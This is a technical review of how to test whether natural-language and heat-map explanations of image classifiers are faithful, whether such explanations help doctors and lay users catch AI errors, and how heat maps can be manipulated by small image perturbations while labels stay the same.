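| Did the snow matter, or the ear beside it? | Alter each separately and run the classifier on both versions |
| Did the shape of the ear matter, or its texture? | Change one, keep the other and run the classifier again |
| Does the classifier usually rely on snow? | Repeat the test on many pictures |

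## Testing the words against the classifier

If an explanation cites snow as the reason for the label "husky", removing the snow should lower the classifier's score for "husky". Anyone who can run the classifier can test this by changing either the picture or the numbers inside the classifier.

### Changing the picture

Suppose the logit for "husky" is 8.0. An editor replaces the snow with grass, and the logit falls to 3.5. In another copy of the original image, the editor replaces the dog's collar with fur, and the logit falls only to 7.8. The snow affected the logit far more than the collar did, whichever of them the caption mentioned. The collar edit also serves as a control, because almost any edit changes the logit a little.

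The simplest edit is to black out pixels, but the result can be very misleading. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels, and classified the results with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As more patches went black, the network increasingly labelled the photographs "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". It mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm whether the researchers removed the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares, and once a quarter of a picture was gone, its labels had little to do with what remained.

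A fall in the score after masking is weak evidence that the masked object mattered. When Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50, the label changed about as often as when they removed regions ranked at random.

This problem affects vision transformers less. They process a picture as a set of patches, so software can leave patches out instead of painting them black, and the transformer in the study usually still gave the same label or a related one. Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels. Training them on pictures with half the patches missing made their labels much more stable, but an auditor who retrains a classifier is no longer testing the one in use.

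Another solution is to fill the gap with something natural. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* used an image generator to remove an object and paint in a plausible background. Ding and colleagues told their image editor what to change and what to leave alone. Both groups tested VLMs, but the same edits would work for a classifier whose explanations come from a separate model. The editor may still make unrequested changes, such as smoothing a texture that the classifier uses.

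An unchanged label does not always refute an explanation. Suppose a classifier can recognise a husky from either its face or its coat alone. If an edit removes only one of them, the other keeps the score high, so someone who tests one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a language model to grade VLMs from 1 to 5 on such edits. Under its grading instructions, the answer should change if the edit removed the answer's primary cause, so the grader has to judge whether the cited feature was the primary cause or one of several. With an ordinary classifier, the auditor can read the logits directly and test features in combination.

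Even a perfect removal can't separate properties that share pixels, such as "snake body" and "scaly texture". An editor has to change one and keep the other. In this invented example, classifier A relies on shape and classifier B on texture:

| Picture | A's logit for "snake" | B's logit for "snake" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 |
| Region for "snake body" covered | 1 | 1 |
| Region for "scaly texture" covered | 1 | 1 |
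| Snake's shape with smooth skin | 8 | 2 |
| Scales on a flat sheet | 2 | 8 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the classifiers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* includes a variant in which the editor changes an object's colour, but the researchers recorded only whether the explanation mentioned the object, so an explanation that cited the object's shape would pass.

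Image generators are getting better at changing one property at a time. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a layer of named concepts into a generator, so that a user can switch a concept on or off while most of the picture stays the same. The generator also preserves correlations between features, which keeps the pictures realistic but could change a second property along with the one the user wanted to test.

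### Finding phrases for a classifier's features

The alternative to editing pixels is to change the classifier's features directly. Just before its last layer, a classifier has condensed the picture into a feature vector, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers that the last layer turns into logits. Software can change those numbers, but nobody knows which changes correspond to "scaly texture".

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, borrowed the names from CLIP. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph of a lobster lies close to the words "red food". The researchers trained a single linear layer to predict CLIP's vector for a picture from the classifier's feature vector:

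$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big\lVert W f(x)+b-E(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's feature vector for picture $x$, $E(x)$ is CLIP's vector for the same picture, $N$ is the number of training pictures, and $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, software can map any feature vector into CLIP's space and measure its similarity to any phrase.

The translation worked surprisingly well. Some networks trained on ImageNet photographs without labels could sort photographs into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy, using CLIP's phrases as category names. Most networks recognised colours better than CLIP did, but most were barely better than chance at recognising digits.

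Text-To-Concept finds phrases that fit everything the feature vector contains, including information the last layer ignores. In one example, a classifier labelled a picture "cat" and the method returned "cushions". For a picture of an American bullfrog, it returned "distinctive ribbit sound".

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tried to isolate the features behind the label before translating them. Their method, TEXTER, works in three steps:

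1. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the label's logit, and keeps the top six.
2. It generates an artificial picture that activates those six features strongly, called a concept image.
3. It runs the classifier on the concept image, translates the resulting features into CLIP's space and returns the most similar phrases from a list of 130 candidates.

For a picture of a cat, the concept image led to the phrase "whisker spots". TEXTER can also explain a label that the classifier rejected. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER produced "slender antennae" for the wrong label and "slithering through vegetation" for the right one. This suggests that the classifier had mistaken twigs in the background for an insect's limbs.

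The concept images need to preserve what drove the label, so the researchers classified them to check. ResNet-50 gave 92% of them the original label. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, because its individual features mix several patterns. The researchers then added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the feature vector as a longer list of mostly zeros, so that each entry tends to have a clearer meaning. This raised the transformer's figure to 99%.

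The evidence for the phrases is weaker. The main comparison measured how well the phrases matched the concept images, but TEXTER had used those same images to choose its phrases. When the researchers compared the phrases with the original photographs, Text-To-Concept did better than TEXTER, though that test rewards phrases that describe the whole scene.

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran a masking test. They used software to find the region that best fitted each phrase and delete it step by step while recording the label's score. With ResNet-50, the average score during deletion was 0.280 for TEXTER's phrases, 0.300 for phrases picked at random from the list and 0.308 for Text-To-Concept's (lower is better). TEXTER's advantage over random phrases was larger for some other networks. They acknowledge that masking works poorly for overlapping properties, and that their measures of meaning do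 not show whether a phrase describes what caused the label.

### Scoring a phrase by its effect on the logit

Their next method, FaithTrace (2026), uses the same translation into CLIP's space but adds the classifier's last layer to the calculation. It measures how fast the logit would rise if the feature vector moved in the direction that makes it fit a phrase better.

Let $z$ be the feature vector and $h = Wz + b$ its translation into CLIP's space. Let $\hat t$ be CLIP's vector for the phrase, scaled to length 1, and let $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$. The similarity between picture and phrase is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

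$$s=\frac{\hat t\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

To find the change in $h$ that raises $s$ fastest, differentiate with the quotient rule. The gradient of $\hat t\cdot h$ is $\hat t$, and the gradient of $\lVert h\rVert$ is $\hat h$, so

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}=\frac{\hat t}{\lVert h\rVert}-\frac{\hat t\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,\hat h=\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\big(\hat t-s\,\hat h\big)$$

The bracket contains the phrase's vector minus the part that already points the same way as the picture's. That part drops out because making $h$ longer does not change the angle. A change in $z$ changes $h$ by $W$ times as much, so the chain rule carries the direction back into the classifier's own features:

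$$v=\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\,W^{\top}\big(\hat t-s\,\hat h\big),\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Scaling $v$ to length 1 ensures that every phrase gets a step of the same size. If $g_c(z)$ is the logit for label $c$, a small step $\epsilon$ in the phrase's direction changes it by

$$g_c(z+\epsilon\hat v)-g_c(z)\approx\epsilon\,\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\hat v$$

The FaithTrace score is $\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\hat v$, the rate at which the logit rises.

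Suppose a classifier has only two features, and the gradient of its "brambling" logit is (2, −1). The logit rises with the first feature and falls with the second.

| Phrase | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "feeding on ground" | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| "orange plumage" | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 |

A step of 0.1 towards "feeding on ground" raises the logit by 0.04, and the same step towards "orange plumage" raises it by 0.22. FaithTrace therefore returns "orange plumage", even if the photograph shows the ground just as clearly.

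Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A negative score means that moving towards the phrase would lower the logit, so the phrase counts against the label it is supposed to explain. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Source of the top phrase | Mean score | Share with a negative score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | −0.041 | 85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% |
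| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% |

No method that chooses from the same list of phrases could do better than FaithTrace in this comparison, because FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest score and the test measures that same score. The 3.6% represents the 36 pictures for which every candidate phrase had a negative score, so it reflects the list rather than FaithTrace's choice from it. The table is more informative about the other two methods, because neither selects for the score. If the score is sound, about a quarter of TEXTER's top phrases and two-fifths of Text-To-Concept's point the wrong way.

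More than four in five random phrases had negative scores, even though language models wrote them to fit the label. This is a reason to doubt that the score is entirely sound. The classifier may not use most of the features the phrases describe, or the directions for different phrases may share something that lowers the logit whatever the phrase means. The published comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

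### Larger steps and suspected shortcuts

A further test in the FaithTrace paper moves the feature vector by larger amounts, from 1% to 32% of its length, both towards the phrase and away from it. It measures the label's lead over its closest rival, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Including the rival makes the test informative, because the last layer of ResNet-50 is a weighted sum, so doubling the step only doubles the change in the label's own logit.

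To continue the example, suppose the gradient for the rival label "goldfinch" is (2, 0). A step of length 1 towards "feeding on ground" raises the brambling logit by 0.4 and the goldfinch logit by 1.2, so brambling's lead over goldfinch shrinks by 0.8 despite the phrase's positive score. The same step towards "orange plumage" raises them by 2.2 and 1.6, so the lead grows by 0.6. Similarly, on ResNet-18, a smaller network, moving towards Text-To-Concept's top phrases raised the label's logit on average but slightly reduced its lead. FaithTrace's phrases increased the lead on all five networks, and by more than any other method's. This makes the result less circular, although the test still uses the directions FaithTrace computed.

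The researchers also generated pictures to match the altered feature vectors. Moving a vector towards "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures, and moving one towards "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feathery patterns. These pictures are the most direct evidence that the directions match the meanings of the phrases, but the paper includes only a few.

FaithTrace's most useful results for an auditor are suspected shortcuts. For a picture labelled "goldfish", its top phrase was "glass aquarium". For a jay that a classifier had mistaken for a little blue heron, its top phrase was "wetland habitat", which scored 0.059, while Text-To-Concept's was "bird in motion", which scored −0.009. Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, which supports FaithTrace's explanation. A caption of the bird would not have pointed to the habitat. The natural next step would be to edit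 the aquarium out of the goldfish picture and run the classifier again, since that test does not depend on CLIP.

Such a check matters because the score measures sensitivity rather than contribution. With a weighted sum as the last layer, the gradient is the same for every picture. A high score for "glass aquarium" means that more of whatever the phrase stands for would raise the logit. It does not prove that an aquarium raised the logit in this picture, or even that the picture shows one. This is a practical concern because a language model wrote 100 of the list's 130 phrases from the label alone, while the other 30 came from a VLM that had also received the picture.

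### The borrowed space

All three methods rely on the linear layer to translate the classifier's features correctly. Moayeri and colleagues report that, for many pairs of networks, such a layer explained more than 60% of the variation in the target's features. That is impressive for such a simple tool, but it can leave almost 40% of the variation unexplained.

The layer may also translate features incorrectly in a way that affects explanations. It is trained to predict CLIP's vectors and can use any feature that helps. Suppose a classifier has one feature for orange feathers and another for twigs, and birds with orange feathers usually sit among twigs in the training pictures. The layer may then use both features to predict what CLIP encodes as orange plumage, so the direction for "orange plumage" becomes (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). If the classifier relies only on twigs, with a gradient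 of (0, 3), the correct direction would give "orange plumage" a score of 0, but the mixed direction gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The phrase then looks like a strong reason for the label, although the classifier ignores orange feathers.

CLIP's weaknesses also affect this test. Its text encoder often ignores negation, so "a dog without a collar" is hard to test. It also handles digits poorly, which matters because printed numbers and watermarks are typical shortcuts. The researchers trained the translation on everyday photographs, so a classifier of tissue slides would need a new translation and an image-and-text model that can handle slides.

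These methods are also limited to the phrases on their list. If a classifier relies on a scratch on the camera lens, and no language model listed "scratch", none of these methods can find it. Like the VLMs that describe highlighted regions, the language models that write the list tend to suggest what people would expect.

### Sentences built from the classifier's own units

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, avoided the translation by starting with individual units, here the channels of a convolutional network. Their system uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the label's score back through the network and picks the ten most influential units. The tool MILAN finds the training pictures that activate each unit most and writes a short phrase about what they have in common. The system also records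 which of nine parts of the picture activated the unit. GPT-4 then turns the phrases and locations into a few sentences.

For a picture labelled "lakeside", the text mentioned water in the lower half and "volcanoes and mountains" in the upper half. The word "volcanoes" probably reflects the pictures that MILAN found more than it reflects the lake.

The researchers tested the explanations by altering both the picture and the network. Annotators covered the parts of a picture that an explanation mentioned with white rectangles, up to half of the picture's area. In a reverse test, they covered everything else. Annotators also chose up to five units that matched each explanation from a list of MILAN's phrases, and the researchers switched those units off. For comparison, the annotators did the same with texts from a captioning model and from NLX-GPT, a VQA model that explains its answers.

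| Text | Label changed after covering the named parts | Label changed after covering everything else | Label changed after switching off units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Built from units | 88% | 66% | 66% |

The text built from units did best on every test (in the middle column, lower is better). The covering results need some caution, because large white rectangles can change a convolutional network's label wherever they are, and a longer text gives annotators more to cover. In the middle column, two-thirds of the labels changed even though everything the explanation mentioned was still visible. Either the text had left out something important, or the white areas had confused the network.

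Switching off units avoids unnatural pictures, and a rise from about 20% to 66% is large. Part of the rise may come from vocabulary, since GPT-4 wrote the text from the same phrases that appeared in the annotators' list. Still, the test shows that readers could use the text to find units that influenced the label, which has not been shown for any of the systems that describe crops.

The method's weak points are the phrases MILAN produces and GPT-4's final rewriting. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that MILAN and the relevance method both sometimes make mistakes. A unit that MILAN labels "water" might respond to ripples or to the colour blue. In a separate check, 8% of GPT-4's texts contained information that was not in the notes, and 44% left out information from the notes. The classifier, a ResNet-18, was also poor, labelling only 41.4% of the validation pictures correctly.

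*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method for naming features by activating them. It gives a VLM an empty image, switches on one feature in the image encoder and asks the language model what the image shows. The description therefore comes from the feature's effect instead of from a set of example pictures. In such a set, the feature may have responded to something less obvious than the subject the pictures share. The method requires an encoder with a language model already attached, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

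### Agents that run experiments

An agent can also test a description before reporting it. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Vision a set of tools for experiments on other networks. The agent, MAIA, can look up the pictures that most activate a unit, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to each. It writes short programs that combine these tools, looks at the results and revises its hypothesis. For example, if a unit seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test this.

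The researchers built 85 artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. Some responded to one thing, such as stripes, others to either of two things, and others to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to those of human experts with the same tools 53% of the time.

A more practical experiment used a classifier of four dog breeds. Each breed appeared with one type of background in the training pictures and a different one in the test pictures. The classifier scored 73.1% on the test. MAIA examined 50 units and chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new last layer that used only those 22 units, still trained on the same unbalanced pictures, scored 83.7%. Selecting 22 units by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%, and a random 22 gave about 70.5%.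 This is good evidence for MAIA's judgments, because acting on them fixed part of the problem. With balanced pictures, the statistical method did better still, at 86.5%.

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs human supervision. It sometimes drew conclusions from too few pictures or favoured its first hypothesis, and its image tools sometimes failed to make the requested edit. They found it safer to ask the tools to change a bow tie to a plain shirt than to remove it. Agents of this kind remain in use. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, uses MAIA to label visual concepts over 25 rounds, with instructions to prefer experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time.

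SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, also tests its own hypotheses. Another language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high if the hypothesis is right and others that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores do not differ clearly, SAIA starts again. It first concluded that one classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but the scores did not fit. Pictures of children playing with the bears scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis.

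The researchers tested SAIA on 130 classifiers with planted dependences, such as a bird detector whose score fell when there was no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better than MAIA's, and the predictions improved as SAIA revised its hypotheses. However, a language model that compared the descriptions with the true dependences judged SAIA's better than those of other methods only about 60% of the time for strong dependences. SAIA also did worse on dependences that go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that gave men higher scores. The researchers suspect that SAIA's own expectations limited the hypotheses it tried.

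SAIA found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings about widely used models are more specific than a caption of a highlighted region could be. But a generated image of a classroom also contains desks, books and children, so a higher score does not show which of them mattered. An auditor would have to edit them one at a time to find out.

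Agents also tend to stop too early. In a test on ten more classifiers, each built to depend on two properties, SAIA found both properties in four of the five classifiers that required both. When either property was enough, it found both in only one of the other five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. MAIA never found both. An agent's report that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks may therefore be correct but leave out another shortcut that works just as well.

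## Whether verbal explanations help people catch errors

Most people who read an explanation see a label and a reason and have to decide whether to accept the label, without being able to edit the picture or switch off parts of the classifier. Experiments on whether the reason helps have measured whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict what the model will do, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

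### Advice on chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with some context about the patient and one finding suggested by an AI, such as "pneumonia". They rated each finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

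Twenty of the X-rays came with the advice alone, twenty with a Grad-CAM heat map, twenty with a written explanation and twenty with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but one classifier gave all the advice. A generator trained on radiology reports wrote the explanations from the classifier's features and predicted label. The generator therefore resembles Hendricks and colleagues' bird system more than a separate VLM.

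Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who had only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Total accuracy can hide this kind of over-reliance. Suppose a verbal explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. If 70% of the advice is right, accepting more of it adds 7 points to their total accuracy, and accepting more wrong advice subtracts 3. Their total accuracy rises by 4 points, although they have become worse at catching errors.

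Three radiologists also rated the explanations for clinical accuracy, which is different from faithfulness. Explanations helped when right advice came with an accurate explanation or wrong advice came with an inaccurate one. In those cases, participants with both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. In the opposite cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate text, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

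Given that last figure, a better captioning model may not fix these systems. A caption can correctly describe a real shadow and still accompany a wrong diagnosis, and its accuracy makes people more likely to believe the diagnosis.

When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful. Their ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern. A highlight in an obviously wrong place is probably easier to notice than a mistake in a sentence that reads like any other radiology report.

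The effects are modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The benefit of combining text and heat maps remained significant when the quality of the explanations matched that of the advice.

### Explanations that people like

After the test, the participants ranked the four versions. Their preferences did not follow their performance.

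| Shown with the advice | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share who ranked it last | Seconds per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 2% | 42.8 |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 9% | 43.1 |
| Nothing | 2.98 | 48% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 41% | 39.6 |

Participants liked text explanations best, although these made them most likely to follow wrong advice. They also judged the version with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, even though both were equally accurate.

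The hip-fracture study that Oakden-Rayner described measured only how much people liked the explanations, as did the bird watchers' rankings in Hendricks and colleagues' study. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) asked five doctors to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and to score the explanations from 1 to 10. Heat maps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0 and the two together 8.8. A radiologist separately checked the sentences generated for 200 fractures and found that 98% described the type of break appropriately and 90% its location. But all 30 cases that the doctors scored were real fractures, so the scores don't show whether the explanations would help doctors reject a false alarm.

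Explanations can also raise trust without improving decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians used an AI that located and named the features dermatologists look for. They diagnosed no more accurately than they did with an AI that gave no explanation, but they trusted the AI and their own diagnoses more.

### Predicting what the model will do

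Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, tested 90 people in more than 10,000 trials. Participants saw a picture and a question, and guessed whether a VQA model would answer correctly. They saw its answer only afterwards. One group of 15 had no explanations. The other five groups had one of the following:

- a map of the model's attention
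- an attention map that they could redraw, to see how the answer changed
- a map of the objects the model attended to
- boxes, a diagram of how the objects were related, and text
- all of the explanations together

People with explanations predicted better than people without them, but the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong. This is encouraging, because those are the cases a user needs to spot. However, higher helpfulness ratings for the explanations went with better predictions when the model was right but worse predictions when it was wrong.

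The study shows little about the effect of text alone, since no group received only text. The sentences were also unusual in that people had written them to describe parts of the pictures, and software then picked the ones that overlapped most with the model's attention. Participants who saw everything were no more accurate than those who saw less. In interviews, some said that there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted one another.

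An uninformative explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. One group received maps that were unrelated to the classifier and marked whatever was visually striking in a picture. That group predicted less accurately than people who received no explanation.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

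*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of fluent text explanations. In the study, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin disease with help from AI. They saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a large language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

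The language model's text helped lay people most when the AI was right, raising their accuracy by about 13%, according to Xu in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. When the AI was wrong, the text lowered their accuracy. Experienced physicians benefited from the assistance whether the AI was right or wrong. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis.

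Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a text explanation or a heat map, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation (48.8%). Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed with the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

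In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was wrong on four. When the AI was wrong, people who saw text explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw the AI's probability for each option did so 37.5% of the time. The differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The text and the heat maps came from different models, so any difference between those two kinds of explanation may be partly due to the models.

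Text explanations helped much more on written logic questions. In a study of 80 people split into four groups, those who saw a language model's reasoning corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also accepted more of its right answers, 89.2% compared with 62.5%. This is probably because readers can check each step of a written argument against the question. The model used for the logic questions was also newer and may have written better explanations.

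Wrong explanations may still hurt people's performance after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with help from an AI and its written explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered the accuracy of the person and the AI together, and people also did worse when they later worked alone.

### Asking one's own questions

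*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduces a game in which the player has to pick out a secret picture from several similar ones by asking a VQA model about it in ordinary language. Each question takes a point off the player's score. The model makes mistakes, so the player also has to judge which answers to believe.

In the controlled version, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five pictures each. Most workers alternated between sessions with and without explanations. The explanations included attention maps and sets of related questions with the model's own answers.

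| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Related questions and answers | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |

Attention maps alone had no significant effect. Players won more often with explanations they had rated as excellent before learning the result. Explanations that independent judges rated as wrong lowered the win rate, perhaps because they led players to distrust correct answers. In games where most of the model's answers were wrong, players did significantly better if they had seen at least one reasonably correct explanation.

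In one game, the model answered that there was a toilet in the secret picture, and the fourth picture plainly showed one. The related answers showed that the model had also detected a toilet in the fifth picture, probably because it had mistaken a bathtub or sink for one. The player asked whether there was a sink and then correctly chose the fifth picture. The related answers helped expose the mistake because they came from the same model that the player was trying to judge. A separate VLM that recognised the sink would have described it correctly and hidden the mistake.

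Two later experiments let people question someone about heat maps. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 60 people chatted with a human expert they believed was a program, and another 60 read about the heat maps for 15 minutes. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. The classifiers gave the same labels to five pictures, so only their heat maps differed. With Grad-CAM heat maps, the people who chatted improved from 82% to 92% correct, while the readers went from 81% to 79%.

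The study of EMCEE, the chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained to discuss heat maps, repeated this test with 60 people. Twenty talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 only read. With SHAP maps, EMCEE's users improved from 48% to 80%, LLaVA's users from 48% to 60%, and the readers from 44% to 48%, though each figure comes from only five people. Conversation also raised trust, even when people still chose badly. After discussing integrated gradients with EMCEE, people picked the best classifier only 44% of the time (guessing would give 33%), but their trust in the method rose from 3.85 to 4.50 out of 7.

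These are good results for teaching people to read heat maps, but weak evidence about catching errors. The researchers deliberately chose pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible maps, so anyone who learned to pick the most sensible map would succeed. That rule fails when a classifier highlights the right object for the wrong reason. Neither experiment measured whether people noticed a wrong label.

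### Why the results differ

Text explanations led to over-reliance in the studies of X-rays and skin disease but helped players in Ray and colleagues' game. The content of the explanations probably accounts for much of this difference. The X-ray text gave reasons for one label, while the related answers in the game gave players several chances to notice a model error. Most systems that caption a highlighted region produce text more like that in the X-ray study, especially if the prompt includes the predicted label.

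The benefit of an explanation also depends on how well people can do the task themselves. A physician who can diagnose a rash can check the AI's reason against their own judgment, while a lay person may have only the AI's reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that people in one image-classification study often succeeded despite poor heat maps, perhaps because they could recognise the objects themselves. Tests with easy pictures can therefore make bad explanations look harmless.

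The measures of success also differ. To catch an error in the X-ray study, a participant only had to reject the suggested finding. In the puzzle study, the participant also had to find the right answer. People working without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, so a low recovery rate partly reflects how hard the puzzles were. Alipour and colleagues' participants judged the model's answer before seeing it, so it could not sway them as the AI's suggestion did in the skin study when it was shown first.

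None of these experiments measured how many wrong labels people caught when they could question a separate VLM about the region a classifier had highlighted. The skin study comes closest because it combined a diagnostic model with a language model's explanations, but its participants received a fixed text. A direct test would need a good share of wrong labels, including some with convincing captions, and a comparison group that saw only the classifier's confidence.

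## Changing the heat map while the label stays the same

Questioning a VLM about a highlighted region depends on the heat map highlighting the right one. Heat maps can be unreliable without any interference, but someone with access to the classifier can also change them deliberately, either by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice or by retraining the classifier. In both cases the labels stay almost the same, so an accuracy test shows little or nothing wrong.

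### Small changes to the picture

Adversarial perturbations, which are usually too small to see, are best known for making classifiers give wrong labels. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for perturbations that changed the heat map but kept the label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a convolutional network had labelled correctly, and changed each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested heat maps made with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on a picture with its activity on a reference picture.

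Even random noise of this size pushed, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels out of the top 1,000, although the maps kept their overall shape. Perturbations designed to move the heat had a far larger effect. For a photograph labelled "trailer truck", they moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but they could still be manipulated.

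Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. If $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ the change to it, $g$ the network's output, $h$ the heat map and $h^t$ the target map, the altered picture has to meet three conditions:

$$g(x+\delta)\approx g(x),\qquad h(x+\delta)\approx h^t,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\ll 1$$

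The output stays nearly constant, the heat map comes close to the target, and the change to the picture is small. The first condition is stricter than keeping the top label the same, because it covers the probabilities of all the labels.

Dombrowski and colleagues met these conditions for six methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each method, they drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, took the target map from one photograph and altered the other to match it. A photograph of a dog ended up with the heat map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". No label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) repeats this kind of test on 100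 pairs and reports that its own method, SRD, kept more of the original map than five older methods.

Newer models that match images with text have a similar weakness. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered images given to three versions of CLIP, whose heat maps show how well each patch fits a phrase. In one image labelled "bench", the heat moved from the bench to the background. The overlap between the hottest patches before and after (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered) was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. No label's probability changed by more than 0.004.

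These figures reflect smaller changes than the bench example. Two regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 still share two-thirds of their area, and the maps on Flickr30k moved much less than that.

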